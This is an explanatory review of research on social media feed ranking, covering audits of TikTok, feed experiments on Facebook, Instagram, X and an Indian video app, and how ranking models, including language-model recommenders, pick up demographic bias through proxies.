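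Most of the tilt came from attack videos. Democratic accounts saw videos supporting Republicans about as often as Republican accounts saw videos supporting Democrats (2.9% and 2.3%). The share of videos attacking Democrats was 14.2% for Democratic accounts, while the share attacking Republicans was 5.8% for Republican accounts. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reported that about 27% of the recommendations of Donald Trump's own videos went to Democratic accounts, while about 15% of the recommendations of Kamala Harris's went to Republican accounts.

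Publicly visible measures of popularity did not fully explain the Republican tilt in TikTok's feed. The researchers drew random samples in which a video's chance of selection depended on its likes, comments, shares, the channel's followers or some combination of these. None of the 48 versions produced as large a Republican tilt as the real feed, and most of the measures would have favoured Democrats. However, TikTok also has private signals that outsiders can't include in such a test.

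The starting videos may also explain the imbalance. The researchers matched the channels for followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers by the kind of creator they watch, this difference could have affected the recommendations. The team could also classify only videos with English transcripts, about 26% of all recommendations, and each account ran for one week. The audit therefore shows a clear imbalance in what new accounts received, but not whether TikTok's rules, the available videos or something else caused it. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the team's similar 2023 audit of YouTube found a tilt to the left, so the method doesn't always find a tilt to the right.

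### Politics, vaccines and cooking on TikTok

Pecher and colleagues tested whether TikTok's recommendations become more political or more one-sided over time. They gave 68 automated accounts an interest in US politics, vaccination, climate change or the flat-earth conspiracy theory, usually from one side of the argument. A language model judged whether each recommended video matched the account's topic and side. The accounts watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped other videos after a second or two. All but four accounts also watched and liked cooking videos. Most accounts ran for about an hour a day over 15 days in September 2025.

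The researchers started 32 accounts with 25 videos on a contested topic and 25 on cooking. Cooking soon dominated these feeds, and the contested topics almost vanished. Another 32 accounts, eight per topic, started with only the contested topic and then also watched any cooking videos that appeared:

| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days, all eight accounts |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
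| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Politics quickly took up about 60–80% of the feed and mostly stayed at that level, while cooking eventually overtook or replaced the other topics. TikTok may suppress topics that attract misinformation, but the accounts had also signaled interest in cooking by liking every cooking video they saw. Hashtags about vaccines and about US politics were used a similar number of times, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference.

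Accounts that liked only left-wing or only right-wing political content mostly received videos from their own side. Neither group received significantly more such videos than the other, and the mix did not become more one-sided during the 15 days. This supports the idea of a filter bubble, but one that formed almost immediately and did not grow.

The result was different for four accounts that liked videos from both sides equally over nine days in January 2026. At the start, about 85% of the political videos they received opposed the right, and by the end about 90% did. Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite tilt in 2024. But the 2026 result rests on only four accounts, and Pecher and colleagues say that events in the United States at the time may have made such videos more common and more popular. The earlier audit also used accounts that watched everything, while these accounts liked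 particular videos. A tilt found during one election campaign may therefore not be a lasting property of the platform.

### Division through following and reposting

Even without a sophisticated ranking model, people may divide themselves by choosing whom to follow. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* with a simulated network of 500 users. They based each user on a real respondent to an American election survey, and a language model decided what the user posted and reposted and whom they followed. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Users could discover new accounts through reposts, so reposting also affected whom others might follow.

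The researchers measured political division with the E–I index:

E–I index = (follows across party lines − follows within a party) ÷ all follows

The index of cross-party following runs from −1, if everyone follows only their own side, to 1, if everyone follows only the other side. After 10,000 simulation steps, it averaged −0.84, so only 8% of follows crossed party lines. The top 10% of users ended up with roughly 75–80% of all followers.

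The basic version of Larooij and Törnberg's simulation filled half of each feed with popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of ranking. Their claim that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms therefore isn't quite right. A better test is the version that chose strangers' posts by time instead of popularity. It spread attention much more evenly, with the Gini coefficient for followers falling from 0.83 to 0.51, but the political division did not shrink. Raising the visibility of posts from the other party made little difference either, because users continued to engage mainly with their own side. In this simulation, choices about following and reposting were enough to divide the network.

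Real people may be less partisan than the simulated users. The language model was given each user's party and usually a short biography of anyone the user might follow, so it may have relied on political stereotypes. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but they could have relied on the same stereotypes. The simulated users also had no relatives, colleagues or old school friends to follow. On Facebook in 2014, such connections helped keep conservatives among the median liberal's friends.

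## What happens to users when feed ranking is switched on or off

Researchers test whether a feed changes the people who read it by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users and then surveying them. In most of these experiments, switching personalised ranking off for weeks or months had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The one experiment that switched ranking on for several weeks, on X in 2023, moved opinions on current events to the right but did not change how people felt about the two parties.

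### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let academics and its own researchers run joint experiments on consenting users. Meta could not block publication and did not pay the academics.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept the ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). The team recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

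People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from sources that Facebook classed as untrustworthy. They also saw less content with uncivil language, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

None of this measurably changed their political attitudes, including affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often they reported signing petitions, attending rallies or voting, although the researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce political participation.

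A second experiment over the same three months kept the ranking on but adjusted it. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics, including posts that weren't about politics. The study had 23,377 participants.

| Source of the posts people saw | Ordinary feed | Feed with fewer like-minded sources |
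|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the freed space went to sources without a clear leaning than to sources on the other side. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to react to posts from the other side.

The researchers had named eight main outcomes in advance, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. None changed measurably, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that Facebook is a small part of most people's information, and that politics is a small part of Facebook, about 7% of what the median user saw. They also caution that they only removed like-minded content and, for ethical reasons, did not test whether adding more would polarize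 people.

### Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its ranking while the experiments were running. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the control group's feed. In a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the measures began.

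By a rough calculation, ranking without the measures would still have reduced untrustworthy posts, but by about a third instead of two fifths. The ranked feed had about 59 such posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. The measures covered a little over half of the experiment. If they cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% during that time and nothing else changed, the figure without them would have been about 68. The calculation mixes two definitions of untrustworthy content, because Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated reports against them.

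Meta's labels also miss a lot of untrustworthy content. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) notes that Meta's fact-checking partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, and that the research counted everything they missed as trustworthy.

How much Meta told its academic partners remains in dispute. Michael Wagner, appointed by the project as an independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes, though Facebook had announced them publicly. Courthouse News reported that Meta said it had been forthcoming.

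Given this dispute, the null results on attitudes support a narrower conclusion. The chronological experiment compared an unranked feed with an unusually cautious ranking, so it can't show how Facebook's everyday ranking affects people. This is less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both groups had ranked feeds and the measures probably affected them in similar ways.

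### Switching in both directions on X

Most Facebook users in 2020 had used a ranked feed for years. Removing ranking for three months tests whether they change back, which may not show how ranking first affected them. Researchers could test both directions on X because some users had chosen the chronological feed, and the researchers could pay them to switch to the ranked one.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with active American users recruited through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. The final sample was the 4,965 people who answered a second survey about seven weeks later. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. About half of the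 people in each of these groups had to switch feeds, and the researchers compared them with those who stayed. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to ranked | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to Republican issues (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
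| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Views Ukraine's President Zelensky negatively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Turning ranking on moved people's policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points towards issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also raised rejection of the criminal investigations into Trump by 5.5 points and negative views of Zelensky by 7.4 points. Turning ranking off had no measurable effect on these opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarization or the party people identified with.

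People who switched to the ranked feed ended up with opinions much like those of people who had used it all along. This would be expected if ranking had already shifted the long-time users' opinions before the study began, though the groups also differed in other ways.

The size of the effect is uncertain because only 1,206 participants had started with the chronological feed. Switching to the ranked feed moved them 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index that combines all the opinion questions, but the data are compatible with shifts from 0.04 to 0.21. The null result for turning ranking off is more certain because it comes from 3,759 people. Their index moved only 0.02 standard deviations, also to the right, so a reversal as large as the original shift would probably have been detected.

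Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues say the sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

### New follows and the rival explanation

To find out why the effect ran in only one direction, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. At the start, 784 people did so, and at the end, 599 did.

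| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Ranking added activist and entertainment content to feeds and removed more than half of the news. It raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents.

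Switching ranking on also affected whom people followed. Among those who started with the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to ranking followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. Conservative activists accounted for the whole increase in follows of political activists. People who switched ranking off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

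Gauthier and colleagues propose that these follows make the effect last. If someone using the ranked feed likes a conservative activist's post and follows the account, the activist's posts will still appear when they return to the chronological feed, which shows everyone they follow. The extension data fit this explanation. After the seven weeks, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds, whichever feed they had been using. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to ranking than for those who had stayed chronological. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

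The proposal explains why an effect would persist better than it explains how opinions changed in the first place. The extra follows came from about 4% of people, and comparing group averages can't show whether these were the people whose opinions changed. The experiment also didn't switch ranking on and then off again for anyone. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that the persistent follows explain the difference between switching ranking on and switching it off. The paper itself says only that they help to explain it.

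The rival explanation is that the two starting groups were different kinds of people. Users had to choose the chronological feed, and those who did were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the results stayed much the same. They also found no significant evidence that people who resembled users of the chronological feed reacted more strongly to a switch. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits. Someone who dislikes having an algorithm choose for them might both avoid the ranked feed and react unusually to it. An experiment that assigned people the ranked feed for seven weeks, then removed it for a random half of them, would separate the two explanations.

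### Short sessions on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of adding slanted recommendations on a site built to resemble YouTube. Its four experiments used real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control and the minimum wage, and had 8,883 participants in total.

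In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For one group, three recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the other group, two took each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions roughly a week before the session and again immediately after it.

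The slanted recommendations had no significant effect on most measures of opinion. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

But the two groups watched nearly the same things. Slanted recommendations raised the share of chosen videos that matched people's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over five videos, that is about a third of a video more for liberals and a little over half a video more for conservatives. Such a small change in viewing was unlikely to move opinions much.

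The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. Moderates' opinions shifted modestly towards the side they were shown, but the increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect than the constant ones. This counts against the idea that rising extremity makes videos more persuasive within a single session. Liu and colleagues say their results can't rule out effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

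### Random selection on an Indian video app

A chronological feed still depends on whom a person follows, so switching to it removes the ranking but keeps many of the ranking's past effects. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, avoided this problem by working with an Indian app similar to TikTok, given the pseudonym TipTop. Its roughly 200 million users mostly watch a feed of recommended posts and seldom follow one another.

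From February to the end of 2023, the company switched off personalisation for a random 2 million users and left it on for a control group of 6 million. It replaced the 2 million users' learned preferences with random values close to the average user's, so their feeds came to resemble an average feed. The users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service and did not know they were in one. Kalra analysed the 231,814 active users who used the app in Hindi.

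The study focuses on posts that a Google model rated as "toxic". Among political posts, these were mostly attacks on Muslims. In the first month, people without personalisation saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the app. They saw about 212 posts instead of 247, and about 6.5% of those were toxic instead of 7.7%. Roughly half of the drop therefore came from the lower share of toxic posts, and half from people using the app less.

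The averages combine opposite effects on different users. People who had previously seen the most toxic content saw about half as many toxic posts, down from 38 a month. Those who had previously seen the least saw 13 instead of 10, because personalisation had shielded them from some of the toxic posts in an average feed.

Sharing of toxic posts fell by 20%, less than viewing did, because users became more likely to share the toxic posts they saw. The users who had seen the most toxic content reduced their use of the app the most and reported spending more time on other platforms. Telephone surveys after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and Kalra could rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points. But only about 40% of those called responded, and users who had moved to other apps may have seen similar posts there.

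Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes drive most of this behaviour. The results support that conclusion for adults who had already used the app, but they can't show where those tastes came from, since personalised feeds may have helped form them before 2023.

### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments doesn't explain why their results differ. The Indian experiment ran for more than ten months and found no change in attitudes, while the experiment on X found a change after seven weeks.

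The choice of questions explains part of the difference between the X and Facebook results. Ranking on X affected opinions about current events and policy priorities, which people may change more easily than which party they like. Many of the Facebook measures also recorded how closely people's views matched those of their own side. If a feed pushed everyone a little to the right, conservatives would score as more consistent and liberals as less so, and the average might not change. But Nyhan and colleagues found no significant difference in effects between liberals and conservatives. Turning ranking off on X also had no effect, even on the questions where turning it on had changed people's answers.

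About half of the posts in the X sample were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so the same change in ranking could alter a person's political reading much more on X. X's ranking also favoured one side across all users, whereas the Facebook experiment tested the effect of content that agreed with a user's own side.

The explanation that best fits the difference in results is whether ranking was switched on or off. None of the three experiments that removed personalised ranking from people who were used to it found a change in attitudes, but switching ranking on for seven weeks on X did change them. The three experiments covered Facebook, Instagram, X and TipTop, in the United States and India. The change in attitudes was found among 1,206 people on one platform in one summer, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

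Persistent follows can't fully explain why switching ranking off has so little effect, because users of the Indian app follow hardly anyone and their attitudes did not change either. People may simply keep their opinions once they have formed them. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether give the follows explanation some support, since leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarization. Changing an existing ranking can also affect how people feel about their opponents, as researchers found when they reordered posts on X by hostility.

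### What ranking teaches the people who post

All of these experiments compare people who draw on the same supply of posts. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November 2026, David Clementson argues that such comparisons miss a gradual change in that supply, as ranking gives some messages more attention and people who post learn which kinds get it. Experiments could therefore find little short-term persuasion even if ranking were seriously damaging public discussion.

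An experiment that switches ranking off for some users can miss how ranking has changed what people post. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 posts would be angry if no platform used ranking. After years of ranking, writers have learned that anger gets attention, and 30 of every 100 posts are angry. Researchers then give some users a chronological feed, where they see 30 angry posts per 100, while users with the ranked feed see 36. The experiment correctly measures a difference of 6, but users with the ranked feed see 16 more angry posts per 100 than they would if no platform used ranking. The experiment misses the other 10 because they appear in both groups' feeds.

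Researchers usually treat a fixed supply of content as an advantage. Kalra notes that changing the feeds of 1% of users didn't change the incentives of creators on the app, which makes the effect on viewers easier to isolate. Liu and colleagues, however, list the fixed supply of videos as a shortcoming of their own work and of nearly all research on YouTube.

Clementson argues about what to measure, but the size of the effect remains unknown. To estimate it, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities that mostly read one another, such as the speakers of one language, and compare what people in each community write over the following months. Some writers would probably adapt within days, since they can see how many likes each post gets. Others might leave and new ones might replace them, which could take years.

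## How ranking models learn prejudice from past behaviour

A ranking model can give some groups of writers less attention than others for equally good posts, and writers adapt to the attention their posts get. This can happen without anyone instructing the model to do it, whenever readers react slightly less often to one group's posts and something in the data distinguishes those posts from others.

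### From a small gap in clicks to a large gap in exposure

Suppose two groups of people, A and B, write equally good posts. Nine in ten readers click on 10% of the posts they see from each group. The remaining readers click on 10% of A's posts and none of B's. Across all readers, A's posts get a click 10% of the time and B's 9%.

The ranking model has no record of who belongs to which group. But members of B may live in different towns, use different expressions or have different followers from members of A, and the model has data on some of these features. A feature that stands in for another is called a proxy. A new post has no clicks yet, so the model predicts its click rate from the average for similar posts in the log. If the proxies separate the groups well and the posts don't differ in any other way the model can detect, it will predict 10% for every post by members of A and 9% for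 every post by members of B.

Sorting by these predictions puts all of A's posts above all of B's. Suppose a page shows ten posts, five from each group, and the chance that a reader sees a post falls evenly from 100% at the top to 10% at the bottom.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate | 10% | 9% |
| Places on the page | 1–5 | 6–10 |
| Average chance that a reader sees the post | 80% | 30% |
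| Clicks per 1,000 visits, all five posts | 400 | 135 |

Readers click on 10% of the posts they see from A and 9% of those from B, but B's posts get 63% less exposure than A's. Every reader gets this page, including the nine in ten who treated the groups alike. A personalised model could learn which readers avoid B, but it needs a long history for each reader and otherwise uses the average for all readers. The new log contains three times as many clicks on A's posts as on B's. If an engineer corrects it for position bias, the correction will recover the original click rates, and the next model will produce the same order.

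*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example with six applicants for a software job. Between 78% and 80% of employers would find each of the three men relevant, and between 75% and 77% each of the three women, so ranking by relevance puts the women in the bottom three places. Under a standard formula in which exposure falls with the logarithm of position, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, or 45% less. (The paper gives 30%, apparently from the difference between the two averages.) Singh and Joachims note that the three-point gap in relevance might exist only because 3% of employers are biased.

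Real posts also differ in subject, length and other ways, so the predictions for two groups usually overlap. Suppose the average gap is still one point and predictions within each group follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is 5 points, a random post by A outranks a random post by B 56% of the time. If it is half a point, that rises to 92%. The less information a model has about an individual post, the more the post's rank depends on its group's average.

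Pooling data across users affects the people who receive recommendations as well as those whose work is recommended. *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (2023) examined widely used film recommenders and found that the errors and stereotypes they introduced most affected people with unusual tastes and minority groups in the data, such as women and older users. Simpler algorithms tended to stereotype more but were less biased on the study's other measure. Giving underrepresented users more weight in the training data reduced stereotyping and improved the recommendations.

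Prejudice in the data can also lead a model to favour the people it was directed against. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that the result depends on whether the prejudice affects which cases enter the data or how people judge them. Suppose prejudiced editors put any decent post by A on the front page but only outstanding ones by B. The log will then show B's posts getting more clicks on average, and a model trained on it may rank B's ordinary posts too high. A real feed's log can contain both this kind of prejudice and the kind in the example with readers, where the clicks themselves were prejudiced and the model inherited that prejudice.

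### Quick choices and considered ones

A one-point gap in clicks need not mean that readers consciously prefer one group. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, start from psychological research showing that people are more prejudiced when they choose quickly than when they think about it. They predict that a model trained on quick choices will favour users' own group more than one trained on considered choices. For a post by someone outside the user's group, they write the chance of a click as:

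P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−interest × (1 − bias)))

Bias is zero for posts from the user's own group. For out-group posts, it is larger when the user chooses quickly than when they choose slowly. With an interest of 1, the chance of a click is 73% for an own-group post. For an out-group post, it falls to 71% if bias is 0.1 and to 67% if bias is 0.3. Bias lowers the chance of a click only when interest is above zero, which corresponds to a click chance above 50%. Below that, the same bias would raise clicks on out-group posts, so the formula works better as an illustration than as a description of a real feed.

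Agan and colleagues tested the idea with a film-choosing task on nearly 1,000 Americans. Participants picked four films from a list of up to 42, shown three at a time, and received a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review under an invented name, such as "Jamal F." or "Meredith H.", that suggested the recommender's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the films couldn't explain a preference for some names. They told half the participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. On average, the rushed group took 3.8 minutes and the unrushed group took 5.7.

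The researchers then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same set of other participants. They repeated the experiment with 753 white men, which made it easier to define a participant's own group.

| Advantage of films recommended by the participant's own group | Unrushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| General sample: chance of being chosen | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
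| General sample: place in the model's ranking | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
| White men: chance of being chosen | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| White men: place in the model's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

These figures come from the paper's regression table, but its text gives 1.4 points instead of 0.9 for the unrushed general sample. In the general sample, hurry clearly increased people's preference for their own group. Among the white men it did not, and neither of their preferences was large enough to rule out chance.

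The model trained on the white men's rushed choices nevertheless favoured their own group more than the model trained on their unrushed choices did. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages away much of the random variation between individual choices, so a bias too small to detect in the choices can show up clearly in the ranking. But if participants picked a few more films recommended by their own group just by chance, the model would also raise its predictions for all such films, and the gap would look just as consistent. The ranking gap would reduce the out-group's exposure either way, but it doesn't prove that the participants were prejudiced.

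In a third experiment, 757 white men made rushed choices from a list that was either in random order or ranked by the model trained on the rushed choices of earlier white male participants. The model ranked own-group recommendations 8.3 places higher on average, about the same effect as a film being in the participant's favourite genre. Compared with random order, ranking increased the preference for own-group recommendations by 3.5 percentage points. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, because people see fewer out-group items and are less likely to choose the ones they see.

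Because the result among white men was weak, it is important to repeat the rushed comparison. Agan (2025) registered two larger versions under the title *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments*. In each, 1,600 white men were to choose five films. One version gives rushed participants five minutes and the other gives them one minute, because the team does not know how rushed people must be before their choices become automatic. The experiments were due to run in July 2025, but the registry entry still had no results in March 2026. The original paper was released as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in January 2023 and does not appear to have been published in a journal.

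### Two Facebook rankings in the United States and India

Agan and colleagues also compared two Facebook rankings, News Feed, which orders posts, and "People You May Know", which suggests new friends. People react to posts quickly but consider friend suggestions more carefully. In a survey of 300 users, a combined measure of deliberation was 0.22 standard deviations higher for adding friends than for reacting to posts.

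Between March and October 2020, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer on Zoom. They went through the first 60 posts in their feeds and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each post by a person. The interviewer noted each poster's apparent race. Some participants also went through their first 60 friend suggestions. The team repeated the audit in India, where it defined groups by religion, mainly Hindu and Muslim, instead of race.

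The next table shows the advantage a user's own group has at equal ratings. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | Users | Own-group advantage (places) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, News Feed | 662 | 1.19 | 0.78 to 1.60 |
| United States, friend suggestions | about 440 | −0.24 | −0.66 to 0.19 |
| India, News Feed | about 180 | 1.11 | 0.33 to 1.89 |
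| India, friend suggestions | about 170 | 0.15 | −0.53 to 0.83 |

In both the US and India, News Feed ranked out-group posts lower than own-group posts that users wanted to see just as much. The US gap was about as large as the effect of a 0.7 standard deviation difference in stated interest, but this was only a little over one place in 60. Own-group posts in the US were 2.2 percentage points more likely to appear in the first ten, while in India that chance did not measurably differ.

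The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias, as the theory predicts. The contrast with News Feed is clear in the American data but weaker in the Indian data, where a rough calculation shows that it could be due to chance. The American sample was mostly young, female and well educated. When the researchers reweighted it to match the population, the estimate for friend suggestions became too imprecise to rule out a bias as large as News Feed's.

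Participants may have overstated their interest in out-group posts to avoid seeming prejudiced, in which case News Feed may have ranked posts by what they really wanted. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race. When the team asked 50 of them what they thought its purpose was, none mentioned race. The average ratings for the two groups were also nearly equal, which the researchers argue participants could hardly have arranged while rating dozens of posts. They also say the same dishonesty should have produced an apparent bias in the friend suggestions.

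That last reply is weak because participants rated friend suggestions by how familiar they were with each person, not how much they wanted the suggestion, and they had little reason to exaggerate their familiarity. "Equal ratings" therefore means equal interest for posts and equal familiarity for friend suggestions.

The two rankings differ in more than how quickly people choose. News Feed orders posts by people and groups that users are already connected to, while friend suggestions offer new connections, partly from friends of friends. The researchers also recorded only the first 60 suggestions, so they couldn't tell whether Facebook left out-group members off the list altogether. News Feed may favour close friends, who are more often of the same race. In a smaller sample, the researchers set aside posts by family members and still found a gap of 1.16 places, but they did not do the same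 for close friends. The film experiments isolate the effect of hurry better than the Facebook audits, which show a gap on a real platform but don't establish its cause.

Agan and colleagues also report signs of a double penalty on Facebook. Own-group posts made up 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed and 59.9% of the posts that about 100 users had recently reacted to. But the first figure seems to be a share of all posts, including those by companies. Judging by other figures in the paper, the user's own group wrote about 63% of the posts by people in the first ten places. If so, the reactions added no further penalty.

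The researchers suggest that a platform could survey a small sample of users to learn which kinds of posts they click on less than their stated interest would predict, then raise those posts in the ranking. The platform wouldn't need to define the groups in advance. The researchers did not test this correction.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Removing it from a model's inputs prevents the model from using it directly, but the proxies remain. The model in the example with groups A and B never had the attribute.

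*Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (2023) measured how much information about gender remains in a recommender when gender is removed from its inputs. The researchers trained a commercial podcast recommender twice, once with users' gender as an input and once without, then tested whether a simple classifier could recover gender from each user's embedding. The classifier was right 99% of the time with gender as an input and just over 82% of the time without it, compared with 50% for guessing. Without gender as an input, the model had reconstructed most of the information from listening habits.

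The researchers also measured how strongly the recommender associated sports podcasts with men and true crime with women. Removing the gender field weakened this association by only about a fifth. Some of the association reflects real differences in what people listen to rather than prejudice. But even without the gender field, the recommender can't distinguish a woman's own taste for true crime from an assumption based on other women.

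One Facebook tool found new people for an advertiser by their similarity to existing customers. After a legal settlement, Facebook offered a version without demographic inputs for certain kinds of ads. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) compared the two versions and found that their audiences were similarly skewed by political views. The results also suggested that the new version could still produce racially skewed audiences, although the researchers had to estimate race because Facebook doesn't report it.

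Deleting group membership from the data can even make bias harder to correct. *Bias In, Bias Out?* notes that letting an algorithm use race can sometimes reduce racial discrimination. In the A and B example, engineers could include group membership during training, so that the model attributes the one-point gap to the group instead of to its proxies. They could then set the group to the same value for every post when ranking, as some systems do with position. This would also remove any part of the gap that reflects readers' real interests, and a company may not have the group data or the legal right to use it. But even checking whether the groups' exposure differs requires knowing which posts come from which group.

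### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a written prompt to have a language model pick or rank items. X's Phoenix uses a similar kind of network but learns what to rank from engagement. A general language model learns associations from vast amounts of text before it receives any of a platform's data, so a new site with no record of user behaviour could have a biased ranking on its first day. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of this research, describes how such associations can favour mainstream or culturally dominant items over local and niche ones. The wording of the prompt and the order of the candidates can also change the results.

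*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of text, engagement data and stated identity. The study used 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter users who had given their age, race, politics and other details in a survey. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, repeatedly chose ten posts out of 100. The researchers varied the instruction and how much information accompanied each post.

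When the models saw only the text, they preferred longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues. This changed whose posts they chose:

| Authors | Share of chosen posts minus share of rejected posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | −2.7 |
| Left-leaning | +3.8 |
| Right-leaning | +2.6 |
| Centrist | −4.9 |
| Black | −1.6 to −2.7, depending on the model |

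Topic explains part of the difference by age. News and social issues made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of posts by those aged 18 to 24, so a model that selects more news will also select more posts by older authors, even without information about their age. When Pagan and colleagues accounted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical association between a demographic group and being selected shrank by about a third. Most associations remained, and the study doesn't establish whether they come from other features of the writing or from the models detecting authors' demographic groups.

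Adding likes, reposts and follower counts generally widened the gaps, because the models favoured posts and authors that already had attention. The authors they chose averaged about 57,000 followers when the input was only text and about 116,000 when it also included each post's engagement figures. Older authors were an exception and lost part of their advantage. Adding each author's race, age and other characteristics to the input as well changed little, so withholding those details would have made little difference.

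The instruction mattered more. When the researchers asked for controversial posts, the share of men was 11.5 percentage points higher among chosen posts than among rejected ones, but there was almost no gap when they asked for popular or engaging posts. The text alone accounted for 72% of the overall demographic skew when they asked for controversial posts, compared with 29% when they asked for engaging posts, where engagement and follower data accounted for 58%.

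These are differences in exposure, and some may be justified. The experiment had no readers, so it can't show whether people would have wanted the posts that the models passed over. The sample was older and more centrist than Twitter's users. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may rank posts differently.

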